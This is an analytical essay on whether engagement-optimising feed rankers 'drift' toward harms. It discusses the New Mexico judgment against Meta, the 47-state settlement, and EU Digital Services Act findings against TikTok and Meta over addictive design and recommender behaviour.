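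The comparison fits drift fairly well, because a factory owner is responsible for the factory's smoke despite gaining nothing from the smoke itself. On this view, Meta could be liable for a by-product of its optimisation that nobody at the company wanted.

Meta also argued that its services are private. The dance hall, horse corral and junkyard in earlier New Mexico nuisance cases were private too, but their neighbours had complained of noise, flies or smoke. Biedscheid found that the harm from Meta's platforms had likewise spread to schools where teachers struggle for pupils' attention, overcrowded emergency rooms and police units investigating sexual extortion.

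A public nuisance is a harm to the community, which is different from a gap between what users get and what they want. The dance hall can be a nuisance even if everyone inside is enjoying themselves. A feed that wasted only the guitar student's evenings probably wouldn't qualify, however much the student regretted losing them.

### What the ranking did and what Meta knew

The clearest example of drift in the New Mexico court's findings concerns sexual predators. Facebook and Instagram recommend accounts that they predict a user will engage with. Arturo Bejar, a former director of engineering at Meta, testified that the product is very good at matching people with their interests, including adults whose interest is little girls. In June 2019, internal research found that teenagers made up 26% of the people Meta recommended to "groomers", adults who win children's trust in order to abuse them.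 In an October 2020 message, an employee blamed the People You May Know feature for 80% of the rule-breaking connections between adults and minors.

Probably no one at Meta wanted this. A system that predicts engagement can produce it without being instructed to, because an adult who follows teenagers' accounts is likely to engage with more of them. But by the summer of 2019 the company had its own figures, so it chose its response knowing about the problem.

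The evidence on compulsive use is more about features that people at Meta had chosen. Biedscheid drew on several internal documents:

| Date | What the document contained |
|---|---|
| 2018 | A description of autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications as "addictive-like" |
| May 2020 | A warning that teenagers' judgement and foresight are still developing, and a diagram leading from fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent |
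| August 2022 | Figures showing that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week behaved in ways associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used it at hours likely to displace sleep |
| June 2023 | A statement that ranking for teenagers was "especially driven by engagement terms" |

The documents are good evidence that Meta knew its features could encourage compulsive use and kept them, but weaker evidence that Meta intended compulsive use. The 2020 diagram comes closest to showing intent, though it could be describing an effect without recommending it. Biedscheid found that Meta had knowingly designed its platforms to maximise engagement, including in ways that harm teenagers, and concluded that there was a nuisance under both the statute and common law.

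Narayanan testified as an expert witness that Meta's developers set the goals its algorithms pursue and could set others. He found that Meta commonly relied on very short experiments. It could instead measure value over long periods, or ask users more often what they value. If a company knows about such alternatives and keeps optimising for engagement, that looks more like a choice. However, the judgment doesn't cite a test in which one of these alternatives made teenagers better off, so it establishes that Meta had options but not how much they would have helped.

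Biedscheid was also unimpressed by what the judgment calls Meta's "exasperated surprise" that teenagers weren't using its AI chatbots as instructed. In the judge's view, any company should expect teenagers to misuse a chatbot. The judgment orders Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots. The same reasoning could apply to feed ranking. After a decade of research on engagement, a company would struggle to claim it couldn't have foreseen what a feed might learn from late-night viewing.

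### Did Meta's platforms cause the harm?

Under New Mexico law, a cause must contribute to a harm and be a significant link to it, but it doesn't have to be the only explanation. Much of the statistical evidence came from Zachary Ward, an expert in decision science, who analysed a 2023 survey of the state's pupils and reviewed medical research. Ward estimated that 1 in 10 New Mexicans aged 11 to 17, or 21% of those with a mental health concern, had at least one that they wouldn't have had without social media.

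Ward adjusted for other differences recorded in the survey. But unhappy teenagers may also use social media more, and a single survey can't easily distinguish that from social media making them unhappy. Three of Meta's experts testified that studies don't definitively establish that social media harms mental health. The New Mexico court found their analysis too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together, including testimony from doctors and experiments in which people who cut down on social media became less lonely and depressed. The court also noted that none of the three experts regularly treats patients, but that has little to do with whether a study can establish causation.

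The ruling leaves the scientific dispute open. Researchers can wait for better studies, but a judge has to decide on the evidence presented, and in most civil cases a claim succeeds if it is more likely than not to be true.

A bigger difficulty in studying drift is that Ward's figures cover social media as a whole, including the effects of bullying by classmates and of every other platform. They can't show how the same teenagers would have fared using the same apps with a different ranking. The experiments that did change the ranking, including Stray and colleagues' six-month trial, found no measurable effect on well-being or life satisfaction, although they weren't designed to study teenagers.

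Meta could also point out that other apps are more popular. In a 2024 survey by the Pew Research Center, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. Biedscheid replied that how teenagers use an app matters as well as how much, and that school staff complained most about Instagram. The other companies' share of responsibility reduced what Meta had to pay but didn't excuse Meta.

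### An order that leaves the ranking alone

On top of the $375 million in penalties, Meta has to pay $567 million into a fund, of which $420 million is for treatment. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year programme, but Biedscheid limited it to five years because a longer one would have covered harms that don't yet exist. The judgment also decides which changes Meta must make for users in New Mexico:

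| Change | Decision |
|---|---|
| Never recommend a minor's account to an adult who isn't connected to it | Ordered |
| Stop most notifications to minors from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours | Ordered |
| Hide the number of likes on posts from minors, unless a parent agrees to show it | Ordered |
| Limit minors to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram | Ordered |
| Restrict autoplay and infinite scroll | Refused |
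| Change how the algorithm selects and ranks content | Refused |
| Appoint an independent child safety monitor | Refused |

The New Mexico court agreed that autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations contribute to compulsive use. But it held that the state's requests about the algorithm were too vague to enforce and would be like putting Meta into receivership. It also found that they would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post. And since only Meta was in court, the court worried that strict limits might damage its business and send its users to rivals. The 2020 election experiment gives some support to the worry about rivals, because people who lost Facebook and Instagram's usual ranking spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

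The judgment states that it grants no relief concerning algorithms, but its ban on recommending minors to unconnected adults changes how a recommender works. The ban is narrow enough to check, and it requires Meta to prevent a specific result without prescribing what to optimise. A similar rule for compulsive use would be much harder to write, because a video that someone enjoys at seven in the evening can be a problem at midnight.

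If the guitar student were sixteen, lived in Santa Fe and watched lessons on Instagram, the app's notifications would mostly stop at 10 p.m. But if the student were already watching, the same ranking model would still supply one video after another. The monthly limit works out at about three hours a day, and the student could use all three between 9:30 p.m. and 12:30 a.m.

An appeal could delay even these changes. Meta's five-year compliance period began with the order, but it pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

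### The settlement with 47 states

A trial in a much larger case, over teenagers' addiction to social media, ended later that month without a verdict. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram, and that 47 states dropped their claims in return.

The sum is 30 times the New Mexico fund, so Meta presumably thought it had a serious chance of losing. But companies also settle to limit bad publicity and avoid years of appeals, and a settlement isn't a finding that the claims were true. The settlement brought the states money and safety measures sooner than a contested verdict would have, but without a ruling on whether Meta's optimisation had caused the harm.

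### Risk assessment in the European Union

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives very large platforms duties of their own. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), a blog on constitutional law, the European Commission's first case of the year against TikTok concerns whether TikTok assessed and reduced the systemic risks that arise from the platform's design. The Commission doesn't have to prove that anyone at TikTok meant harm or that a particular user was injured.

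In February the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender. It preliminarily found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission said TikTok should phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender.

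The July finding against Meta was similar. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) says Meta should turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". The European Commission is still investigating separately whether Meta's recommenders draw users into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar content.

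Infinite scroll and autoplay are plainly the operator's choices, but a recommender's behaviour is harder to attribute. In November the Commission issued a separate finding against TikTok over its recommender's behaviour. In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), officials describe this as the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommender and, as far as they know, the first anywhere. They say TikTok's recent settlement in Alabama doesn't go as deep into the recommendation system.

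The investigators chose to study videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as people describing what they eat in a day. One such video may be harmless, but the officials worry about the effect on someone who lingers on a few and then gets hundreds, as the feed adapts to what keeps them watching.

The Commission also found that refreshing the feed helps users avoid unwanted videos only briefly, and that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while. The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok's algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026) reports that, according to the Commission, viewing time takes priority over a user's choice to see less of something. If that is right, the guitar student could reject videos about feuding guitarists, watch the next one to the end anyway, and get more of them. The button favoured in Shirali's analysis helps only if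 the algorithm gives it enough weight.

Of all the cases, this finding comes closest to measuring divergence, because it compares what users ask for with what the feed delivers. The officials analysed about 20,000 videos and obtained internal documents, but outsiders can't properly check the finding yet because the officials keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. The officials also said they hadn't really needed the exact algorithm. Their evidence may be enough to establish that the button doesn't work, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal whether an engineer gave the button a low weight or the model learned that viewing time predicts future viewing better.

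The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal and to rely more on what users explicitly say they want. This would change the optimiser more than anything the New Mexico court ordered. The results might still disappoint, because likes and comments would presumably remain, and Facebook's experience with comments and reshares suggests that these can be poor signals too. Few people use feed controls, so TikTok might also have little to replace viewing time with.

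A proposed EU law, the KIDS Act, would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement when recommending content to children. Because of the word "solely", a platform might comply by giving a tiny weight to some other signal, unless the final text prevents it.

### When a company decides not to look

Meta's own research hurt it badly in the American cases. If nobody there had studied late-night use, the state would have found it harder to prove what the company knew. A legal standard based on what a company knew can therefore discourage it from studying its own optimiser, especially if its lawyers influence the research budget.

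The DSA removes much of that advantage, because failing to look for a risk can itself be a breach. It also produces a record of the risks a company has identified. Martin reports that, according to the Commission, TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments but failed to analyse them properly or introduce suitable safeguards. A company could still learn to write excellent risk assessments and change very little. The Commission therefore has to judge whether the safeguards work, which is much harder than checking that a report exists.

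Martin describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, which found that TikTok had used about 10% of its users as a control group, withholding from them design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of them was a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after the app had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. A control group is the standard way to find out whether a safeguard works, and this one can't show whether the changes would have helped him. But a company that runs such a test knows about the risk and has chosen who goes without the protection, so it can hardly call harm to the control group unforeseen.

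### Free expression, users' posts and a disputed legal basis

A feed is a selection of other people's speech, so a court that orders changes to it affects what people read and watch. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated platforms' decisions about which posts to show as protected expression when they reflect the platform's own standards. It said it wasn't dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond solely to user behaviour. Companies therefore can't easily claim protection for a feed as their own editorial judgement while also blaming its results on an optimiser that only follows clicks.

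A second objection is that the harm comes from what users post. Infinite scroll keeps people awake only if there is something to see, so a claim about scrolling may be a claim about users' content, and Section 230 protects platforms from such claims. The New Mexico court answered that the state was trying to hold Meta liable for its features, not for anyone's posts. It relied partly on *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which a federal appeals court treated the algorithm's promotion of a dangerous "challenge" to a ten-year-old as TikTok's own expressive activity.

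The answer works well for notifications, which can wake someone regardless of their content. It is less convincing for ranking, because ranking means choosing posts. The New Mexico judge seems to have recognised this difficulty, finding Meta liable for maximising engagement but declining to interfere with the algorithm that does it. The Commission's approach in November was more promising. If each video is harmless and the harm comes from seeing hundreds in a row, no single creator is responsible for that harm, and the platform assembled the sequence.

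Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the European Commission's July finding against Meta contestable and argues that the finding's importance is mainly strategic and symbolic. The DSA doesn't define addiction, and what counts as a systemic risk will emerge gradually from dealings between the Commission and the platforms. A company can therefore reasonably complain that it doesn't know in advance how much late-night scrolling the Commission will consider excessive.

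TikTok called the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, and the November finding "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). All three findings are preliminary, and the companies can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker notes that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

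### What would show that the ranking was to blame?

A company can be liable for drift that it discovered but didn't fix, so a finding that it knew about a harm doesn't show how the harm began. Meta's systems recommended teenagers to predators, which is the best evidence in these cases that an optimiser can produce something its operator never wanted. When considering compulsive use, the courts had no reason to separate the ranking from autoplay, notifications and like counts, because Meta was responsible for all of them.

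The remedies may provide better evidence than the verdicts. If Meta complies in New Mexico, teenagers there will get fewer notifications and see fewer like counts, but the ranking will stay the same. Researchers could compare their late-night use with that of teenagers in other states, although the safety measures in the 47-state settlement may blur the difference. A large fall would suggest that notifications and like counts had caused much of that use. If use hardly changed, the more likely causes would be the features that the judge left alone, including autoplay, infinite scroll and the ranking.

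Complying with the Commission's demand would test the ranking more directly. If TikTok stopped using viewing time as a signal but changed nothing else in the app, and users then found it easier to avoid videos they had rejected, that metric would be the likely cause of their earlier difficulty. TikTok could run this trial now on a random group of users.
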